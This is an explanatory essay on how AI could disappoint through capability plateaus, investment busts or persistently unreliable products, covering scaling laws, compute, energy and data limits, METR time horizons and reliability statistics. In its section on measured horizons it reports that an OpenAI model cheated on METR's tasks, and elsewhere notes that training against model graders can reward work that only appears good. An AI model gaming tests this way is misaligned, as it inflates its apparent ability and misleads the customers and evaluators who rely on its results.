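# Futures in which AI disappoints: capability plateaus, investment busts and unreliable products

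## Three ways AI could disappoint

Artificial intelligence (AI) would disappoint if it delivered much less than its developers, investors and users now expect, leaving behind useful but unspectacular tools. This could happen in at least three ways. The models could stop improving, funding for them could run out, or the products could keep making so many mistakes that nobody trusts them to work unsupervised. People often treat these as one event, but each can happen without the other two, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

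### How models improve, and what it costs

Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text, computer code and other output piece by piece. Training adjusts a model's parameters, a huge set of numbers, until its output improves. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) adds a third layer, the "harness", which is the software that connects a model to tools and files. On that account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it draw on that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply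 the knowledge to a job. Progress can therefore stall in one layer while continuing in another.

Pretraining loss is a convenient measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In Raschka's example, a model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "chocolate" a 50% chance, the loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69. At 90%, the loss is about 0.11. Researchers report the average loss over a long text, and lower is better. A low loss does not guarantee that a model can finish a task, though Raschka finds that the two correlate remarkably well.

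Developers have lowered the loss largely by scaling, which means using more data, parameters and compute (the computing power that trains and runs a model). Compute comes from data centres full of specialised chips, so scaling requires capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that should last for years. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four of the biggest US technology companies plan to spend roughly $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres and chips. Whether they recover that money depends partly on competitors who charge very little. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. These models put pressure on the prices of companies that rent out their own models, and they remain usable even if the company that trained them goes bankrupt.

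### Plateau, bust and unreliability

A capability plateau is a period of years in which the best AI systems become only slightly more capable. In a slowdown, which is milder, progress continues but clearly more slowly than before. In a lull, visible progress pauses for some months and then resumes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. If a hypothetical model had a horizon of 16 hours, its successors would reach 128 hours a year later on that trend. If they reached 32 hours instead, that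 would be a slowdown, though still a large change. A rise from 16 hours to 20 over four years would be a plateau. If the horizon stayed flat for eight months and then began doubling again, the pause would be a lull, although an observer in the seventh month would have had no simple way to know it.

The definition of a plateau refers to the best systems anywhere, because one company's troubles can mislead. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that its sharp gains in 2026 came from applying two years of accumulated research at once. Even if this one commenter's reconstruction is right, AI as a whole kept advancing in those years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through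 intermediate steps before they answer.

An investment bust is a sharp fall in both AI-related asset prices and the money available to build and run AI. Both must fall, since a share price can halve while lenders go on lending. An AI winter is a fall lasting years in both funding for AI and interest in it after expectations fail, as happened in the mid-1970s and late 1980s. A bust can be over in a year and leave research largely intact, but it can also bring on a winter. Anton Leicht's essay *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, describes one way this could happen. AI companies depend on governments for permits, favourable rules and large contracts. If politicians conclude from falling prices that the technology was hype, that support weakens, investors see more risk, and prices fall further.

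The third kind of disappointment is persistent unreliability, in which products stay too error-prone for years to run without a person watching. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries and small variations of a task, and a model's best performance is weak evidence of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

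### How the three come apart

The table sets out three futures in which one kind of disappointment occurs without another. They are scenarios, or connected accounts of how a future could unfold, and need not be predictions. A forecast commits its author to what will happen, so events can prove it wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sketches scenarios when it says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman forecasts that a shortage of willing lenders and public hostility to data centres will force companies to postpone or cancel many announced projects. A scenario can be worth writing even if its author thinks it unlikely, provided each step follows from the one before.

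| Future | What the best models can do | Money for AI | Products in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bust without a plateau | Keeps growing | Prices and funding fall sharply | Keep spreading, some under new owners |
| Plateau without a bust | Barely changes for years | Steady profits, little new building | Spread to more users and more trades |
| Better models, unreliable products | Keeps growing | Depends on what supervised use earns | Need a person to check the work |

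In a hypothetical example of the first row, a company borrows heavily in 2026 to build data centres for a single AI developer. By 2028, many of the developer's customers have found that a cheap open-weight model handles their routine work. The developer cannot raise its prices and stops paying rent, the data-centre company defaults, and its lenders sell the buildings for a third of what they cost. The buyer, who has little debt, fills them with customers running a better model than any that existed when construction began. Investors have lost a lot of money even though the technology has improved.

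Something similar happened in the late 1990s, when investors lost vast amounts of capital on fibre-optic networks while the internet itself survived, as Minevich (2026) points out in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*. Leicht gives a more general reason why some investments would be wasted even if AI succeeds. Investors can't buy a stake in AI's importance itself, only in things that go along with it, such as chips, data centres or particular companies, and some of those investments depend on opposite outcomes. If a few countries end up running AI for the whole world, the many national data centres that other governments are paying for lose their purpose. If countries mostly run their own AI instead, investments that relied on a few countries supplying everyone lose out.

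The second row requires more assumptions. Suppose the best model of 2031 is only about as capable as the best model of 2027. Developers give up on ever larger training runs and rely on income from the products they already sell. An insurer builds its claims software around a model that no longer changes every few months. A hospital group in a country where hardly anyone used AI in 2026 starts translating discharge notes with it. There would be plenty of room for that sort of growth. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Leicht saw a hint of a strategy focused on products in OpenAI's decision to give the name GPT-5 to a better product instead of a leap in capability.

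A capability plateau would make an investment bust more likely, because companies that have borrowed in expectation of rapid growth would struggle to make their loan payments if growth came only from slow adoption. A plateau could occur without a bust only if revenue caught up with spending first or companies cut their building plans in time. A bust would also leave less money for compute, which could slow improvement in the models. Leicht doubts that this effect would be strong, arguing that investors have already committed most of the funding for the next few years of construction.

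A hypothetical accounts department in 2029 illustrates the third row. Its AI system can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, but it pays only 97 invoices in 100 correctly. Nobody can tell in advance which three it will get wrong, so a clerk checks all 100, and the firm saves far less than the vendor promised. Mistakes are easier to catch in formal proofs than in invoices. A computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can fail a thousand times with little harm as long as it succeeds once, whereas a wrong payment has left the bank before anyone notices.

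Software falls between the two. Automated tests catch many faults, but a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* found that about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard set of tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Work that depends on judgment looks harder still. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

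### Where things stand in December 2026

The past year's record gives little reason to expect a plateau soon. AI systems have found proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and of a result that settles the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. When the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* appeared, the longest time horizon on METR's chart had already reached 12 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, now finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research itself are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

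Progress in pretraining, which underlies those results, has sped up. In November OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from them that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Still,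 both measures show acceleration. Anyone who predicts a plateau in the next year or two has to name something that will end the trend, such as the shortages of data or energy that Bengio and colleagues mention.

Reliability is less settled. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may arise because staff sometimes give a model a task that nobody could complete. But a gap that large is hard to explain this way alone, and it fits with what Kelly and colleagues found on much simpler questions.

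AI's finances are under visible strain. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $2 trillion in market value in the six weeks after its peak on October 6, Minevich reports, and bonds of the data-centre company CoreWeave yielded more than 16% in October, a level that usually signals distress. About $800 billion of Nvidia's loss came in a single week, after damaging revelations about the company and its chief executive's resignation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026), so the fall doesn't only reflect investors' views of AI. In China, the technology-heavy STAR 50 share index had dropped about 40% from its midyear peak by late October, Sterling notes. Someone can forecast a bust from figures like these, and from the debts behind them, and still accept that the models will keep improving. Krugman and Minevich both call the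 technology impressive or real, but expect investors to lose heavily.

The investment bust, as defined here, has not arrived, at least in the United States, because companies can still raise enormous sums. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering in history, and that its shares opened 34% above the offering price.

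## How capability progress could stall

AI models have improved largely because developers keep putting more into them, and some of those inputs can't keep growing at their recent pace. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) divides the growth into three parts. Better chips have increased the compute that a dollar buys about 1.5-fold a year. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Better algorithms for building and training models have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year.

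Three inputs growing by factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year together increase effective compute about elevenfold a year. This measure treats doubling an algorithm's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. If one input runs short, developers can rely more on the others, so a shortage would be more likely to cause a slowdown than a plateau.

### Why each improvement costs more than the last

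Researchers summarise the link between compute and pretraining loss in a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the results of many training runs. Its simplest form is a power law:

L = E + kC^(-a)

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. The rest, kC^(-a), is the reducible loss. The constant k sets its scale for a given unit of compute, and the exponent a determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

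Suppose that a is 0.05, which is close to early estimates for language models. Multiplying compute by m then multiplies the reducible loss by m^(-0.05). Cutting that loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)^20, or about 8, times as much compute. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much. Even if effective compute grows elevenfold every year, the reducible loss shrinks by only about 11% a year, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each year.

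Small falls in loss have gone with large gains in ability, so this has been less of a problem in practice than it sounds. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. No accepted formula converts loss into abilities. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or need ever larger multiples of it for each equal step. In the second case, slower growth in compute would quickly mean slower progress.

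Developers can also improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

### Money, chips and power

Spending is the input with the clearest ceiling. Sterling puts the 2026 capital spending plans of four of the biggest US technology companies at about $730 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the largest spenders, reported a combined total of a little over $400 billion for 2025, so spending is growing by roughly 75% a year. At that rate, it would reach $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.2 trillion in 2028, $3.9 trillion in 2029 and $6.8 trillion in 2030.

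US gross domestic product (GDP) is about $32 trillion. If it grows by 5% a year including inflation, those four companies' capex would rise from just over 2% of GDP in 2026 to about 18% in 2030. All private investment in the country, including factories, offices and homes, makes up roughly that share today. Some of the capex is spent abroad and some has nothing to do with AI, but excluding that spending would push the date back by only a year or two. If capex grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate of the past decade, its share would pass 30% in 2029.

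If AI greatly enlarged the economy, the economy could support more spending on AI. The limit on that spending is therefore lowest in futures where AI has already disappointed commercially. Spending could also stop growing well before it reached that limit if investors lost confidence.

Turning investment into working compute also takes years. Nvidia has announced Rubin Ultra NVL576, a large system of linked chips, for 2027. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects customers to have installed only a fraction of the eventual total in 2028 and most of it in 2029. Because of delays like this, a company can't quickly fix a chip shortage by spending more, but equipment ordered before a downturn can keep arriving after it begins. The delays also make compute arrive in steps, so the best models may seem to stop improving for some months between hardware generations.

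Electricity could run short even if there were enough chips. According to the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, developers complete the first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses for a single AI company in 2026. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. If chips also became 1.5 times as energy-efficient each year, those runs would need about 2.7 times as much power each year, rising from one gigawatt in 2026 to about 50 in 2030. The United States uses about 500 gigawatts on average.

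Developers have some ways around this. They can spread a training run over several sites, build their own power plants or move to countries with spare electricity. These options add cost or delay but don't require a scientific breakthrough. Genewein and colleagues cite current investment in energy and gigawatt-scale sites as a reason to think growth could continue to the end of the decade.

### Data and algorithms

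Larger training runs also need more text. Since 2022, a common rule of thumb has been to increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, so that each grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold every year, the text has to double every year, reaching 16 times the original amount after four years. People don't write new text that quickly, and the supply of useful existing text is finite.

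Developers can train on the same text more than once, though repetition teaches a model less each time. They can also make the model larger than the rule suggests, which makes training less efficient. Genewein and colleagues think a better substitute is data that AI systems generate themselves, by acting in simulations or in the real world and learning from the results. If an agent writes a program that crashes when run, the attempt is a training example that no human had to write. Such data could make the shortage of text unimportant in programming, but the shortage could remain serious in fields where simulations don't match reality well.

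Better algorithms can substitute for compute. Genewein and colleagues report estimates of efficiency gains from 3-fold to 6-fold a year, and attribute them largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress that comes from many small improvements is less likely to stop suddenly than progress that depends on breakthroughs.

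Algorithmic progress, however, may depend on growing compute. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at one scale and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If the largest runs stopped growing, developers would miss the extra benefit that existing techniques gain from scale, as well as some ideas that only work at larger scales.

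*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how, before 2022, developers divided their compute between model size and training text in the wrong proportions. The post suggests that they took years to notice because the error hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and because the experiments that would have exposed it were very expensive. Both explanations imply that with less compute, developers would have found the mistake later.

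How much this effect matters depends on how companies measure algorithmic progress. If they compare today's best method with one from many years ago at today's scale, much of the apparent progress comes from larger training runs. Davidson guesses that they compare methods only a few months apart, which would keep that error small, and concludes that the effect would probably slow a feedback loop in AI research only slightly. The companies have not published the data that would settle the question.

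### Work that no program can check

Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the result. For example, developers can test each of a model's programs automatically at almost no cost, so the model can practise on millions of problems.

Developers cannot train a model to choose lines of research the way they train it on tasks with quickly checkable answers. The result of a choice may take two years to arrive, and even then it may be due to luck. Developers can ask experts to grade the model's proposals, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Developers can use another model as the grader, but training may then reward proposals that score well without being good. Either way, the model gets less feedback, and more of it is wrong.

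Recent tests show signs of this unevenness. In METR's November update, AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Of Epoch AI's four measures of capability, only one showed no acceleration, and it came from a programming benchmark that allows only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, gains from this training may transfer poorly even between different forms of programming, let alone from programming to choosing a research programme.

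The evidence for a general barrier is still weak. Some habits that models learn from checkable work, such as breaking up a problem and looking for their own mistakes, should help with other work too. Pretraining needs no automatic checker beyond the text itself, and it covers law, medicine and philosophy as well as code, so it can keep producing better judgment as long as it keeps improving. It would be more worrying if pretraining gains were weak and reinforcement learning had also used up the tasks it suits best.

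### Progress by 2030, or slower progress afterwards

These limits support the argument that AI will either make its biggest advances before about 2030 or advance more slowly after that. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it rises 256-fold in four years. If spending then stopped growing and only the 1.5-fold annual improvement in chips remained, the next 256-fold increase would take almost 14 years. Any ability that depends mainly on reaching some unknown amount of compute is therefore much more likely to appear in a given year before 2030 than in a given year after.

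Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that growth will continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, and also plausible that the current approach will reach its "natural" limits by then. The timing of a stall depends on how long investors keep paying, so 2030 is not a fixed deadline. A few years of unexpectedly high revenue would delay the stall.

The table gives a rough estimate of how a compute slowdown could affect time horizons. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), METR originally found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. If effective compute grew elevenfold a year over the same period, it doubled about 3.5 times a year while the horizon doubled about 1.7 times. Each doubling of the horizon therefore accompanied a roughly fourfold increase in effective compute. The table assumes this relationship continues to hold.

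| What changes | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for the horizon to double | Time to go from 16 to 128 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11-fold | 7 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5-fold | 11 months | 2 years 10 months |
| Spending stays flat, and algorithmic progress slows as much as compute growth | 2.1-fold | 23 months | 5 years 8 months |
| Spending stays flat, and algorithms stop improving | 1.5-fold | 42 months | 10 years 5 months |

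The third row, which delays a 128-hour horizon by almost four years, matters most if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Even in the last row, the horizon more than doubles in four years, so progress slows severely but doesn't plateau. It would plateau only if chips also stopped improving, or if additional effective compute stopped producing longer horizons.

The calculation rests on only two historical trends, which may have risen together partly for other reasons. It also assumes a slower starting pace than the recent one, in which the horizon doubled every four months. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a reason to expect that faster pace to end. Developers had been using far less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, so they could increase reinforcement learning compute very quickly until the two were similar. If the acceleration came from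 this catch-up and soon stopped, it would leave progress less than a year ahead of the older trend.

### The evidence of acceleration

The strongest evidence against an approaching stall is the pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A scaling law predicts that the loss would instead fall more and more slowly if compute multiplied at a steady rate.

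With the worked exponent of a = 0.05, reducing the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times as much effective compute even if none of the loss were irreducible, and about 1,000 times as much if 0.4 of it were. OpenAI has not published the exponent for its data, so these figures are only illustrations.

The results also don't show how OpenAI achieved the improvement. Raschka wishes the chart plotted loss against training compute instead of time. The method matters for any forecast of a stall. If OpenAI mostly ran larger training runs, the acceleration is using up the remaining room for spending to grow. If it found more efficient methods, the same budget will go further.

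*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises several doubts about the measurement. The test sample is small, as OpenAI concedes, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the chart understates progress before 2026 and makes the later acceleration look too large. The tokenizer change can't easily explain the steep fall in 2026, which came well after it.

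gw's explanation, in which OpenAI applied two years of delayed pretraining research at once, takes the fall as real but doubts that it will last. The timing fits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, and gw estimates that the company then had five or six months before its next big step, enough for one large training run or several overlapping ones. On this account, the loss should soon return to a gentler decline. A second year at anything like the 2026 rate would be strong evidence against it.

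Broader measures of capability show no comparable acceleration. METR researchers proposed a possible explanation in December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models differ in how well they turn a longer output into a better result, so a sudden improvement in the underlying model need not produce an equally sudden improvement on tests. The sevenfold acceleration has so far appeared only in the loss, so it is weak evidence of how much faster useful abilities are improving.

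### AI as a researcher

AI could also relieve the shortages by doing AI research. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. An AI system that found a way to train the same model with a third of the compute would help its developer as much as tripling the hardware budget. If the resulting better model then found the next improvement sooner, progress could speed up while spending stayed flat.

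METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence that this has begun. According to Mowshowitz, METR found that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the roughly twofold speed-up since October 2025, and observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

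Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company defines this as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That extrapolation depends on each speed-up causing another.

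The recent speed-up in AI progress may have been a one-time gain from a change in training methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its capabilities index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. A comment on METR's study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread, points out that the 2024 speed-up occurred at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best models overall did not reach four times the original rate. The timing would make sense if both companies had learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, Anthropic later than OpenAI.

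If large-scale reinforcement learning caused a one-time speedup at each company, Anthropic's progress should now continue at a steady, faster rate. If AI systems doing research caused the speedup, progress should keep accelerating as the models improve. One year of data since the change is too little to distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI's pretraining results make it harder to attribute the whole change to reinforcement learning, because they don't include its effects.

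Even AI systems that are capable researchers would need compute for their experiments. An agent may suggest 1,000 changes to a training method in an afternoon, but its employer still has to test them, and small tests can be misleading for methods that work only at large scale. The timing of a spending slowdown also matters. A February 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a simple model by Thomas Kwa in which AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032. If spending levelled off in 2029, compute would grow slowly for several years while people still did some of the essential work. The acceleration since February makes an earlier automation date more plausible, which would make this period much shorter.

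### What would have to fail

A capability plateau would require three things. Spending would have to stop growing before AI research could sustain progress without that growth, better algorithms would have to fail to fill the gap, and reinforcement learning would have to stop producing abilities that carry over to new kinds of work. The first is likely at some point, because capital spending can grow at the present rate for only a few more years. Most of the evidence from 2026 is against the other two. A slowdown around 2030 is therefore much easier to defend than a plateau, and a plateau before 2029 would probably need an outside shock, such as a war that cut off the supply of advanced chips.

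Developers could also stall progress on purpose. Kaplan explains that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods. A limit on one input would probably slow progress without stopping it, for the same reason that a natural shortage would.

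A hypothetical stall might begin in 2029, when the largest AI companies stop increasing their capital spending because revenue has grown more slowly than they planned. The last big data centres open in 2030, and the models trained in them are better at almost everything. After that, AI agents keep proposing improvements, but each company has enough chips to test only a few a month at full size, and most of those that worked in small models have no effect in large ones. The models keep getting better at proofs and code until they can do nearly everything that an automatic checker can grade. By 2034 they are much cheaper to run than in 2030, but no better at deciding which drug a company should develop next.

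## Why products could stay unreliable as models improve

AI could disappoint customers even if models keep improving, because an average score omits much of what a customer needs to know, including whether the errors are predictable. Suppose two customer support models each answer 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. One always fails on the same 50, which all concern refunds to closed accounts, so the company sends those questions to its staff and lets the model answer the rest unsupervised. The other model's 50 errors follow no pattern, so someone has to check every answer.

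*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes its definition of reliability from safety-critical engineering. The definition covers whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how serious its failures are. Models' average performance can improve for years without much improvement in any of these.

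### How small errors add up

If any mistake ruins a job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time, but its success rate falls back to about 37% if the job has 1,000 steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model assumes a constant hazard rate, so every extra minute of human-equivalent work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. An agent's chance of finishing a task of length t is then 2^(-t/h), where h is its 50% horizon. The horizon at any other success rate p is h × log2(1/p). The table applies these formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last two columns give the delay between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the stricter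 horizon reaching it.

| Success rate | Horizon | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | none | none |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 11 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 38 months | 66 months |

The half-life model assumes that tasks of the same length are equally hard and that every mistake is final. Real agents often run a test, see it fail and go back to fix the mistake. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps is 90% instead of 37%. Making a tenth as many mistakes without fixing any would have the same effect. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows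 among the weaknesses of leading systems. Mistakes can also make later ones more likely, as when an agent misreads a specification and writes ten files based on the misreading.

Controlled tests provide fairly good evidence for steady compounding. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs and compares several patterns of decline in success as tasks get longer. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success fell by a constant factor with each added unit of length, as the half-life model predicts. In the other eight, success dropped abruptly, and strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

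METR's tests fit the half-life model less well. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of about three. With a fivefold gap and METR's type of curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes, instead of the ten minutes implied by a constant hazard.

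Neither figure was measured. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An agent that is 99% reliable on three-minute tasks may therefore be nearly as reliable on half-hour ones.

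### What the measured horizons leave open

METR's recent measurements are rough even at a 50% success rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR warns its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. In June METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was more than 270 hours if METR counted cheating as success, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, as a customer who needs the work done would.

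The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Newsroom America reports that METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

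A buyer also can't tell from a 50% success rate whether an agent has an even chance on every task or always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the other half. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

This mixture complicates the study of how errors build up. Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that horizon curves can't establish this. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the long tasks it completes will mostly be ones that suit it. Its risk of failure will then seem to fall with task length even if it is constant within each task.

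Either agents become more likely to fail as they work through a task, or the time a task takes a human is a loose guide to how hard an agent will find it. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. For the five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao finds evidence against a risk of failure that stays constant or declines during a task, though only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The second explanation would be better for buyers, because they could learn from experience which jobs to hand over.

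### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that models can be unreliable even when task length isn't a factor. Kelly and colleagues grouped its questions into families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models could answer at least one question in every family, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly. Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time are all right only 89% of the time.

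The test makes models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because its designers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with images than with text. These results matter less to a firm that processes typed contracts than to one that reads photographs of damaged cars.

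Better models seem to be more consistent. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested 12 models three times each on 226 questions about changes in land, based on satellite records. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20 and inconsistent on 13. Its average accuracy was 89%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have been right all three times on only about 70% of questions, instead of 85%. Two weaker models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were inconsistent on 83 and 100 questions.

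Consistent errors are harder to catch, though. A company could run Opus 5.5 three times on each question and have a person review any question on which the answers differed, but this would do little to catch errors on the 20 questions that the model got wrong every time.

### Tests and paid work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six current models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

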